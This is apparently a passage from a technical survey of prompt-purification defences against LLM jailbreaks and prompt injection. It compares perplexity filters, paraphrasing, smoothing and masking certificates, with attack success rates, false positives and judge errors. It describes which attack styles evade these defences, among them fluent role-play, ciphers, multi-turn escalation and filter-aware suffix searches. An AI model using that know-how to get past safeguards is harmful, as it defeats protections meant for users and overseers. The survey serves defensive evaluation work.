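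Misspellings can look as improbable as rare names. A small model trained mostly on English will also assign low probability to text in many less-used languages, so a filter using it may flag an ordinary sentence in Welsh. But the model may split each Hindi character into several pieces, some of which are almost certain given the preceding piece. These predictable pieces lower the average, so a Hindi prompt could have a low perplexity even if the model cannot predict its words. One threshold is therefore unlikely to treat all languages equally. Direct evidence is scarce, and none of the false-positive tests below gives separate rates for code or for each language.

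### How often a perplexity filter flags legitimate text

Google tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model retrieves. In the test, the attacker hid them in an email and tried to make Gemini 1.5 send out the user's passport number. To estimate false positives, the team ran the filter on 1,000 spam emails that contained no injections.

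The filter caught 69% of the attacks made of unreadable tokens on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a false-positive rate of 1%. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 75%, but the report gives the false-positive rate as 1% in one place and zero in another. It caught none of the attacks from two programs that write readable text.

The researchers also tried scoring short stretches of text instead of the whole email, which keeps a long email from diluting a short suffix. With windows of 20 tokens, the filter caught 81% of the unreadable attacks with no false positives, and about 90% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

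These low false-positive rates don't show that the filter would be safe for everyone, because the team chose the threshold to produce a particular rate on those emails. The same threshold could flag far more code or mathematics. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns about such text but did not test it, and adds that there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic.

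Zhang and colleagues found a much higher false-positive rate. With a perplexity filter, all six of their models fully refused between 43% and 45% of 1,000 safe messages from Open Assistant, a collection of real user queries. Without a defence, they refused less than 3%. The rate hardly varied between models, which suggests that the filter itself was responsible. The filter caused fewer refusals on XSTest, between 12% and 20%, even though the prompts there sound dangerous. Those prompts are carefully written, whereas real messages may be very short, misspelled or full of unusual text. The same filter did not change the mathematics score, so a study that measured only accuracy would have missed almost all of the harm.

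By contrast, Mai and colleagues found no additional false refusals with a perplexity filter. The two results are compatible if the thresholds or the kinds of prompt differed enough. *SafeDecoding* (2024) describes a common way to set the threshold, which is to measure the perplexity of the harmful requests in AdvBench with GPT-2 and take the highest value. The filter then lets through every plain AdvBench request, but those are all short and in English. A service would do better to set the threshold using its own traffic and to check code and each major language separately.

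### Making smaller edits

A distance penalty such as λ discourages unnecessary changes, but it does not account for which words matter to the user. Keeping the prompt very close to the original can also leave an attack in place. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, using a simulated robot that follows short written commands. The attacks were slightly altered commands that made the robot complete the wrong task.

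| Edit to each command | Normal success retained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Tidy the spacing | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct the spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the nearest known task | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The last method works because the robot has a short list of known tasks. Replacing a chatbot user's question with the nearest common question would give much worse results, especially for someone asking about a rare drug they take.

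A purifier can also edit only the suspicious part of a prompt. If DiffTextPure hides a quarter of the tokens in a 500-token prompt, it hides about 125 of them. If a detector first finds a suspicious stretch of 20 tokens and the purifier works only there, it hides about five, and the other 480 cannot change. This works well for a gibberish suffix on a long document, but it can still damage a web address that the detector mistakes for gibberish. It is less useful against a role-play story, which may have no separate stretch to remove.

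The safest way to preserve the details of a user's prompt is to let the target model answer the original and use the edited text only for checking, as backtranslation and SENTINEL do. The defence then depends on the check catching the attack, because the target model still receives the original prompt.

### Purifying only flagged prompts

A service can also leave most prompts alone and purify only those a detector flags. Jain and colleagues suggested this for paraphrasing, and Google's researchers mention a similar use for their perplexity filter.

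Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the other 99,900 requests. The purifier then receives 90 attacks and 999 ordinary requests, so about 92% of the prompts it edits are innocent. This happens because ordinary requests are so much more common, even though the detector is quite accurate. The proportion depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

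| Ordinary requests flagged | Ordinary prompts purified | Attacks purified | Innocent share of purified prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 | 92% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 90 | 99% |
| 43% | 42,957 | 90 | 99.8% |

The last row uses roughly the rate from the Open Assistant test. At that rate, selective purification would still edit nearly half of all ordinary prompts.

Purifying only the prompts that a detector flags avoids most of the damage to ordinary requests if the detector wrongly flags just 1% of them. Suppose a service receives 99,900 ordinary requests and 100 attacks, and the detector catches 90 of the attacks. Suppose also that the purifier seriously damages 10% of the ordinary prompts it edits and stops 90% of the attacks it receives. Purifying everything would damage 9,990 ordinary requests and let 10 attacks through. Purifying only flagged prompts would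 damage about 100 requests and let 19 attacks through, of which 10 are missed by the detector and 9 survive purification. The service would avoid 99% of the damage, but nearly twice as many attacks would succeed.

Some users get more false positives than others. Suppose 2% of the ordinary requests contain code or other unusual text, and the detector flags 40% of them. Those requests would account for about 800 of the 999 false positives, and the detector would flag about 0.2% of the remaining ordinary requests. The overall rate would still be 1%, but a programmer whose prompts all contain code would have about two in five of them purified.

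Unusual prompts are also the ones a purifier is most likely to damage. If it damages half of the unusual prompts it edits and 10% of the others, selective purification damages about 420 requests instead of 100. That is still far fewer than the roughly 10,800 damaged by purifying everything, but most of the harm would fall repeatedly on a small group of people.

The false-positive rate also depends on the detector. Google tried ShieldGemma, a model designed to detect unsafe content, to find the injected instructions. It wrongly flagged 31% of the spam emails with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% with Flash. The researchers think this happened because spam resembled the unsafe content ShieldGemma was trained on. Asking Gemini itself whether an email contained an injection reduced the false-positive rates to 2% and zero.

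### Running costs

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of a defence as the extra tokens, time and memory it needs compared with the undefended model. A purifier's overhead depends most on whether it writes text or only reads it. A language model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it normally needs a separate pass for every token it writes, so a purifier that only scores or weakens tokens is usually much faster than one that writes a new prompt.

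The estimates below assume a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer. If a method extracts or guesses the request, they assume that version is 30 tokens long. They count only the tokens generated beyond the normal answer. For SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing, they use the number of copies in *Breaking the Assumptions* and assume that every copy gets a full answer.

| Method | Main extra work | Extra tokens written |
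|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | One pass of a small model | 0 |
| IBProtector | One pass of a small model | 0 |
| Token Highlighter | One forward and one backward pass of the target model | 0 |
| MANATEE | Denoising the hidden states | 0 |
| DiffTextPure with a diffusion model | Several passes of a small model | 0 |
| Token search, 100 rounds | Scoring 51,200 candidate prompts | 0 |
| RID | Several forward and backward passes, then extraction | 30 |
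| Backtranslation | A guess at the request and a second response | Up to 330 |
| CCFC | Extraction and a second answer | 330 |
| Paraphrasing | Writing the prompt again | 500 |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | Nine more answers | 2,700 |
| Semantic Smoothing, 7 copies | Seven rewrites and six more answers | 5,300 |

How long the user waits depends on the service's hardware as well as the number of tokens. With enough hardware, SmoothLLM can process its ten copies of the prompt in parallel, which can reduce the delay, but the service still has to pay for all ten. Mai and colleagues estimated an average delay of only 0.83 seconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM increased both response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B.

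Paraphrasing uses fewer tokens, but the answer can't start until they have all been generated. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token rewrite would take ten seconds. A detector can run while the model writes its answer, because the service can discard the answer if the detector finds an attack.

Xu and colleagues found that rewriting can be slow. Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, added 2,279 tokens and 29.7 seconds, and it sometimes distorted correct answers. Aligner works on the answer rather than the prompt, so it isn't a purifier, but the rewriting is similar. By comparison, the Llama Guard classifier added 636 tokens and 0.82 seconds, and a detector that reads the model's hidden states added 298 tokens and 3.23 seconds.

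Complicated defences can also fail to run. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, 43 of 600 attempts with Self-Denoised Smoothing, which masks and restores seven copies of each prompt, ended in a software error. A more carefully built service would probably fail less often, but each additional model call is another step that can fail.

Selective purification greatly reduces the total computation. In the earlier example, paraphrasing all 100,000 prompts would require 50 million extra tokens if each prompt had 500 tokens. Paraphrasing only the 1,089 flagged prompts would require about 545,000. The service would still have to run the detector on every prompt, but a perplexity filter may add almost no computation if it can reuse probabilities that the target model calculates anyway. Users whose prompts the detector flags would still wait the full ten seconds.

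## Which kinds of attack purification stops

Whether purification is worth its drawbacks depends largely on which attacks a service faces. Purifiers work best against optimised suffixes and do little against other attacks, so an average over many attacks can make them look more effective against the others than they are.

### Reading a fall in the attack success rate

Suppose a purifier cuts the success rate of suffix attacks from 90% to 5% and leaves that of fluent attacks at 60%. A test with equal numbers of each would report a fall from 75% to 32.5%, which describes neither family. The result also changes with the mix of attacks:

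| Suffix attacks in the test | Average without the purifier | Average with the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 32.5% |
| 20% | 66% | 49% |

The purifier is equally good in all three rows. An attacker who could choose the type of attack would switch to a fluent one, so the purifier would lower their success rate only from 90% to 60%.

Real benchmarks have the same problem. When Reš and colleagues tested models with no defence, the median harm score was 10 out of 10 for suffixes found by random search, but 4 or less for plain requests and for requests in other languages. Adding more plain requests to the test would make every defence look better, so Reš and colleagues report results for each attack separately.

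The undefended rate should come from the same requests and the same judge as the defended one. Dang and colleagues also gave every defence on a model the same attack prompts, so that no defence could benefit from an easier batch. The number of attempts matters too. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under generous and tight limits on the attacker's attempts. On GPT-5, one attack succeeded on 81% of requests with up to 50 exchanges and on 46% with up to ten. A defence that did nothing would therefore look effective if it were tested under the tight limit and compared with a baseline from the generous one.

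### An audit with fluent attacks

*Breaking the Assumptions* is the most direct test of how defences that work on the prompt handle fluent attacks. It uses 100 jailbreaks collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub. They rely on role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings, and nobody had adapted them to the defences. The targets were six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a subset of its verdicts.

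Only two of the six defences, Self-Denoised Smoothing and Semantic Smoothing, are purifiers. Self-Denoised Smoothing, which is similar to DiffTextPure, masks 30% of the tokens and has the target model fill the gaps. Semantic Smoothing rewrites the prompt. SmoothLLM adds random typos, which make the text less likely. The other three defences don't change the prompt the model receives, but may block it or stop the conversation. Erase-and-Check, for example, deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains.

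Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defence assumes and what they would expect to see if the assumption were false:

| Defence | Purifier? | What it assumes about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | No | A short suffix carries the attack and fails when a few characters change |
| Erase-and-Check | No | Deleting a stretch at the end leaves a plainly harmful request |
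| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Yes | Refilling masked words removes the attack but keeps the request |
| Semantic Smoothing | Yes | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning |
| Perplexity filter | No | Attacks are less likely than ordinary text |
| Sequential monitor | No | Messages start to look more harmful once an attack begins |

The researchers tested the monitor on multi-turn attacks and the other five defences on the 100 single prompts. The single-turn attack success rates were:

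| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
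| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. But seven of the 11 involve models that refused everything without a defence, so their attack success rates could not fall. On Phi-4 and Granite, the two models whose rates could fall, the rate rose in four combinations and fell in six. Still, neither purifier helped consistently. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's rate but raised Phi-4's by half, and Semantic Smoothing raised both.

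Many of these differences could be due to chance. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts, yet Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% and Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11%. A separate rule about token ratios may explain some of Phi-4's fall. But a filter can't make a model comply with a prompt it would otherwise have refused, so Gemma's rise probably reflects variation between runs or errors by the judge.

The researchers emphasise the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, which has a p-value of about 0.03. One such result among 30 comparisons would not be surprising. The fall from 56% to 28% on Granite is much stronger evidence, with a p-value below 0.001. So the best-supported change in the table is an improvement from a purifier, though on only one model.

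Choosing a different model made more difference than adding a defence. OLMo refused every prompt without any defence, while Granite complied with more than a quarter of them even with the defence that worked best for it.

### Why rewriting can preserve a jailbreak

The audit's explanation is that a role-play jailbreak has no separate part to remove, because the story itself is the attack. Erase-and-Check gave an average success rate of 13.16% whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (an average of 198 tokens at the 50% setting). If the attack had been in a suffix, deeper deletion should have exposed the request.

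A more basic problem is that both purifiers can preserve the attack. When Self-Denoised Smoothing masks 30% of a role-play prompt, the remaining text usually makes the missing words obvious, so a good restorer rebuilds the jailbreak just as it would an ordinary question. Semantic Smoothing, like other paraphrasing defences, keeps the persuasive story when the rewrite is faithful. A rewrite may even help the attacker by expressing the request in words that safety training didn't cover.

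This explanation fits the Semantic Smoothing results well, but it fits Granite's improvement with Self-Denoised Smoothing less well, because a restorer that always rebuilt the jailbreak would have left the attack's success rate unchanged. The researchers suggest that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play to make a difference on a weakly trained model. Comparing the restored prompts with the originals would test this more directly than comparing success rates.

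### Comparing attacks by how likely their text is

The audit contained no optimised suffixes, so it can't show how much better defences do against them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, put both kinds of attack through the same filter. The filter relies on counts of neighbouring tokens instead of a neural network. The probability of a token given the one before it is

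P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) = C(wₙ₋₁, wₙ) / C(wₙ₋₁)

where C is the number of times a token or pair occurs. The researchers added one to the count of every pair, so that unseen pairs don't have a probability of zero. The filter computes the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens and blocks a prompt if any stretch exceeds 38,276. This threshold let through 99.9% of ordinary text.

The test used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ten open models from 2023 and 2024. The average attack success rates were:

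| Attack | No filter | With the filter | Attack restricted to text that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (template and random-search suffix) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (evolved wording) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (reworded requests) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (more readable suffix) | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% for GCG with the filter, but the rates for the ten models average 0.9%.)

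The filter stopped almost all of the PRS and GCG attacks and had little effect on the others. It blocks prompts instead of repairing them, so the table shows which attacks depend on unlikely text, not how well a purifier would work. The other attacks were much weaker on these models even without the filter, so a defence that removed only unlikely text would have been quite useful against ready-made attacks.

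The last column is less encouraging, because restricting the suffix searches to text that passes the filter reduced their success only a little. But a suffix can pass this filter and still read unnaturally. For PRS on Llama 2, the median perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. A purifier with a stricter standard might still change such a suffix. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter until only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2.

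A stricter threshold would also block more legitimate users. Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 69% of the harmful requests when translated into Finnish and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. Since the filter ignores what a prompt means, it would probably reject harmless questions in Finnish just as often.

### Harmful requests in natural wording

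Some attacks contain neither odd text nor a role-play story. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, used language models to generate about 1,000 natural questions related to each of 100 harmful requests, without asking for jailbreaks or using the target model's responses to improve the questions.

GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests. It answered 3% of them at least once when each was asked 100 times with more randomness. But for 89% of the requests, it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the related questions. Most of the related questions failed, with an average of 36 successes per request.

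The team also compared these questions with established attacks on GPT-3.5, an older model. The likelihood column below gives the log-likelihood of the least likely five-word stretch, averaged over prompts. The original requests scored −48. The other columns give attack success rates:

| Attack | Likelihood | No defence | Delete words not in a dictionary | Substitute synonyms | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
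| Natural questions | −55 | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| PAIR | −58 | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| GCG | −145 | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| PRS | −368 | 93% | 11% | 5% | 4% |

Deleting words that aren't in a dictionary is a crude form of purification. It works well against attacks made of gibberish but leaves those phrased as natural questions almost unchanged. A purifier that searched for more likely text would also change these questions little, because they are nearly as likely as the original requests.

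Likelihood does not explain every result in the table. All three defences stopped most of PAIR's prompts, even though these were almost as likely as the natural questions. PAIR revises a prompt until it works on a model, so the prompt's success may depend on its exact wording. The comparison also somewhat favours the natural questions, which had about 1,000 chances per request for at least one to survive each defence.

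Those 1,000 chances also make any errors by the judge matter more. GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and on a separate set with human labels it marked 10.5% of safe examples as unsafe. A single wrong verdict could make a failed request count as a success, so the stronger evidence is that 68% of the requests to GPT-4o had at least ten successful questions. Some of the questions were also milder than the originals. One asked how cybercriminals use infected computers for surveillance, which a security course might well cover.

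The result most relevant to rewriting defences comes from the control experiment, in which Addepalli and colleagues simply paraphrased each request about 1,000 times. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to an average of 22 paraphrases per request, or roughly 2%. Mistral-7B did so for 36%, but it had already answered 35 of the 100 original requests. A paraphrasing defence draws one such paraphrase for each prompt, so it may occasionally turn a request the model would have refused into one it answers.

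### Encoded requests

Encodings deserve more attention than they get in tests of purification. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers to disguise the request and the answer.

If a purifier decodes an encoded request, the target model receives the plain request and will probably refuse it. If the purifier copies the encoded text unchanged, the attack gets through. If it garbles the text, the attack fails, but so does a legitimate request to decode something. A defence that replaces unlikely tokens seems most likely to garble the text, while a capable rewriter could do any of the three.

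Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, measured how well obfuscation works without a defence. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 50 prompts from each of five families. The obfuscated prompts used ciphers, altered spelling, separated letters and other languages. A language model judged the first 500 characters of each answer:

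| Attack | Harmful or partly harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 62.3% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% |
| Role-play | 14.0% |
| Instructions to ignore the rules | 8.0% |
| Direct request | 7.7% |

Only 7.1% of the answers to obfuscated prompts were fully harmful, so most of the 62.3% were partial answers or came with heavy warnings. In a preliminary check, a non-expert human found much less harm than the judge did. The results are decent evidence that encodings can get around refusals, but weak evidence that the resulting answers contain useful harmful information.

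The study's test of paraphrasing used only ten obfuscated and ten role-play prompts on each of two models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B it rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of two prompts. Niloy and Rahaman combined the results for the two kinds of attack, so it isn't clear whether paraphrasing stopped encoded prompts. They also used a cruder judge that counted some refusals as successful attacks, which may have inflated the 45%.

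*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested ciphers separately, on a model that reads both images and text. A defence that asked the question in five different ways and returned one of the answers raised the success rate of a cipher attack by ten percentage points. Using ten versions made little difference. The researchers suspect that the defence gave the attack several chances to succeed, while the undefended test gave it only one. If so, the rephrasing may not have made any individual prompt more dangerous.

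### Multi-turn attacks and newer models

Almost every test of purification uses a single message. The one multi-turn test of a rewriting defence that appears to exist is in *MT-JailBench*. Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of two existing attacks into a new one, CrescendoX, which chooses each message in light of the model's earlier responses. They ran it on 159 harmful requests, with and without backtranslation:

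| Target model | No defence | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 88.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Backtranslation stopped about 15 more requests on Llama 3, a 2024 model. On GPT-4o, also from 2024, the attack succeeded on three more requests with the defence than without it, which could easily be chance. The results may be weak because each answer in a gradual conversation covers only one innocent-looking step, so the request that backtranslation guesses from it looks innocent too.

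*Breaking the Assumptions* doesn't fill the gap, because the researchers tested only the sequential monitor against multi-turn attacks. In 6,000 four-turn conversations, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time, and the monitor raised no alarm in 88% of those successes. The audit compares the 42.1% with a single-turn baseline of 13.3%, but the attacks differ, so the comparison can't show how much the monitor helped. That would require running the same conversations without a defence. Even if every alarm had stopped the attack in time, the attack would still have succeeded in 37.0% of conversations.

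The multi-turn results show that a model's single-turn record can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts without a defence, but 75.7% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded against it. A purifier that does well on single prompts could have a similar weakness.

There is also little evidence on recent models. The newest models in the audit, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, refused every single-turn prompt without a purifier, so neither purifier could raise their refusal rate. There seems to be no published test of a purifier on the leading closed models of 2026.

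*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested models without purifiers, and its results give some idea of which attacks a purifier would face. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. The most effective method, in which a program used the model's responses to search for better prompts, succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on each of three models. Persuasion in a single message succeeded 7.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, 3.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Fable 5. Together, persuasion and the two methods that use feedback accounted for 94% of the successes on Opus 4.8 and 97% on Fable 5. These attacks mostly use fluent language, so removing improbable text would probably stop few of them. The percentages depend on which attacks the testers chose to run.

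### How the judge changes the result

People rarely read all the answers in these experiments. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. About 45% of the answers were harmful. The last column below follows from the other two and gives the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

| Judge | Harmful answers it caught | Answers it flagged that were harmful | Reported attack success rate |
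|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A paper that used the first judge for the undefended model and the last for the defended one could report a fall from 53% to 3% even if both models gave identical answers. The three small chat models may have done badly partly because Gao did not tune their instructions. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that Llama 3 70B missed 42% of the successful jailbreaks with a standard set of instructions and 6% with instructions of their own. Their instructions also raised its false-positive rate from 3% to 10%.

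The choice of judge can even reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack whose success rate, according to a rule-based judge, was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku now looked more vulnerable than Sonnet. In *MT-JailBench*, the success rate of one multi-turn attack on Llama-3-70B fell from 92.5% to 23.3% when three judges had to agree that it had succeeded, while a rival attack's rate fell only from 72.3% to 64.8%.

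Differences in measured attack success sometimes come from a trivial flaw in the judge. Niloy and Rahaman's cruder judge, which searched for refusal phrases, gave a success rate of 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% on the older Llama-3-8B. The language-model judge gave 18.4% and 17.2%. At least 49 of the supposed successes on Llama 3.1 were refusals that the phrase search missed because they used curly apostrophes and its list contained only straight ones.

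Partial answers are another source of disagreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partially successful jailbreaks as successes when it reduces the verdicts to two categories. This is reasonable for a cautious service, but the figure for the obfuscated prompts would be either 62.3% or 7.1% depending on how partial successes are counted.

Using the same judge before and after purification helps, but the judge's errors may not cancel out. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench judge agreed with people on 82% of answers in undefended tests and 90% in defended ones. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a purifier cuts the true success rate from 50% to 10%, the measured rate will fall from 50% to 18%. If the purifier stopped every attack, the measured rate would still be 10%.

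Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In this example, precision is 90% before purification but 50% afterwards, because fewer of the answers are harmful. Using 90% for both would give a defended rate of 16%, whereas the correct figure of 50% gives 9%. People therefore need to label a sample of answers from both the defended and the undefended system.

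Purification can also affect the judge more directly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that gibberish suffixes and obfuscated text can confuse judges. If a judge reads the prompt along with the answer, removing the suffix could change its verdict even when the answer stays the same. The style of the answer can also change the verdict. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal before harmful answers, the three chat models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed fewer than 1%. A purifier that made the target model apologise before giving the same harmful answer could therefore appear to have stopped the attack.

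## What holds in the worst case: certificates and attackers who know the defence

The tests in the previous section used particular attacks, and a better attack could do more damage. Worst-case robustness, a stricter measure, is the share of harmful requests for which no permitted change to the prompt would produce a harmful answer. Nobody can check every change, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens.

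Researchers can still bound the share of requests that stay safe in the worst case. The strongest known attack gives an upper bound. If it succeeds on 30% of requests, at most 70% are safe. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within a stated size can push that share below a stated level.

### Attacking the whole defended system

Testing a defence against an attack gives an upper bound on its robustness, and a weak attack can make that bound far too high. Chen and colleagues, the team behind DiffTextPure, ran their I²-GCG attack on Llama-3-8B with a perplexity filter in front of it. Prompts prepared against the model alone succeeded on none of the 50 requests, while prompts prepared against the model and filter together succeeded on all 50. In a shorter search, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when it accounted for the filter and 8% when it did not, so a paper that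 ran only the 8% test would have reported 92% robustness for a defence that has almost none.

The other deterministic defences, which treat the same prompt the same way every time, did no better. Chen and colleagues point out that real attackers usually know much less than this, so these defences can still be useful in practice.

Defences that change the prompt at random appeared far stronger. DiffTextPure withstood the attack on 80% to 88% of requests and SmoothLLM on 62% to 68%. But the researchers expect the true figures to be much lower, at least for safety detectors, because a 20-token suffix is enough to make a harmful request look like a safe one. The randomness may have kept the attacker's search from finding such suffixes.

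An upper bound can move a long way, as it did for SmoothLLM. In the original experiments, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time against the defence, and *SmoothLLM* reports that an adaptive version of GCG was no stronger. I²-GCG later succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests. The settings differed, and some of the increase may come from how Chen and colleagues judged success, which was by searching replies for refusal phrases. A model given a badly scrambled prompt often replies that the question is a series of unrelated words, and this method counts that reply as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal phrase.

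### The Purple Problem

Vague definitions of harm make it hard to tell why a defence failed. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoided this problem by calling an answer unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They wrote thousands of questions likely to elicit the word, such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three older models with about seven billion parameters never to use it. The trained models avoided the word on all 285 test questions.

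The researchers then added defences and attacked them, first with ready-made suffixes and then with full knowledge of each defence. The attack success rates were:

| Defence | Ready-made suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% on all three models | 76% to 100% |
| Paraphrasing by ChatGPT | 0% to 0.4% | 63% to 90% |
| Examples of refusals | 0% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Extra training on attack suffixes | 0% on all three models | 91% to 100% |

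Almost all the adaptive prompts had a lower perplexity than any ordinary question in the test, so no perplexity threshold could have separated the two. Paraphrasing did slightly better but still failed on most questions. The attacks were simple, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

The purple test bans a common word, which is artificial and may give a model less to go on than training against real harms would. But the test was easier for the defences in other ways, because the definition was perfect and the researchers ignored how useful the answers were. A purifier that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do well with a vaguer definition of harm.

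Checking the answer instead of the prompt solves the Purple Problem completely, because a program can search each answer for the word "purple" and withhold any that contain it. For real harms, the check depends on how well harm is defined. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier as a filter, it rejected 64% of the answers to ordinary reading questions.

### Later attacks on purifiers

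Image purifiers have a longer record than prompt purifiers. PixelDefend lost most of its claimed accuracy within months, and diffusion purifiers have lost some of theirs. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes an attack on the whole purification process that lowered accuracy under attack by about 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. Another attack, from 2025, reportedly still worked after a diffusion purifier had cleaned the images. These purifiers still gave some protection, but less than the first tests suggested.

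Text purifiers have had much less scrutiny. According to the same survey, as of May 2026 nobody had published an adaptive attack on any of the four diffusion-based defences it covers, which include DiffuseDef and MaskPure. The survey does not cover DiffTextPure, whose own team attacked it, or rewriting defences such as backtranslation, which PAIR defeated far more often when it could adapt.

There is already some evidence that MaskPure's measured robustness would fall. Gietz and Kalita generated new attacks against each version of their defence, which is stricter than reusing old ones. One version returned the share of votes for each label, such as 0.8 and 0.2, and another returned 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. Both versions choose the same label from the same votes, yet accuracy on AG News under the stronger TextFooler attack was 69.3% with the vote shares and 84.0% without them.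 The extra 15 points seem to come from hiding how close the vote was, which left the attack with little information to guide its search. An attacker who could get that information another way could probably undo much of the gain.

### A certificate for random masking

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The simplest one applies to random masking. Let x be a plain harmful request, and let the system mask each token with probability β. The measured safety, s(x), is the share of masked copies that the system handles safely, for instance by flagging them as harmful.

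Now let x′ be an attacked version of the same length that differs from x in d tokens, and mask the same positions in both. With probability βᵈ, the masks cover all d differences. The two masked prompts are then identical, so the system treats them the same way. In the remaining cases, which have a total probability of 1 − βᵈ, assume the worst: the system is always safe on x and never safe on x′. Safety can therefore fall by at most that amount:

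s(x′) ≥ s(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

At β = 0.9, a measured safety of 0.95 guarantees 0.95 − (1 − 0.81) = 0.76 for two changed tokens. With less masking, the guarantee disappears quickly:

| Changed tokens | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 5 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.54 |
| 10 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.30 |
| 20 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.07 |

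The bound holds for any model and for an attacker who knows everything except where the masks will fall. But if each message gets one fresh random masking and the system is safe 76% of the time, an attacker who sends the same prompt ten times has a 94% chance of at least one success. To prevent this, a service can mask many copies of each prompt and block the prompt if the share of flagged copies exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the example at β = 0.9 would be secure against up to five changed tokens.

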